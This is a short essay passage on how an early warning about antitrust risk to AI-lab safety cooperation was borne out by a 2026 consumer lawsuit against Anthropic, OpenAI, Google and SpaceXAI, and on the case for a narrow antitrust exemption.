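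A forecast deserves more credit when it names a particular obstacle that most people overlooked. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues warned, in a footnote and an appendix on antitrust law, that competitors who share research plans could get into legal trouble even if their aim is safety. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes what happened six years later. Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

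On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They may well lose, but the threat of triple damages still gives companies a reason to say less to each other about safety. A government that wants them to cooperate could remove that threat by passing the kind of exemption Amodei asked for.
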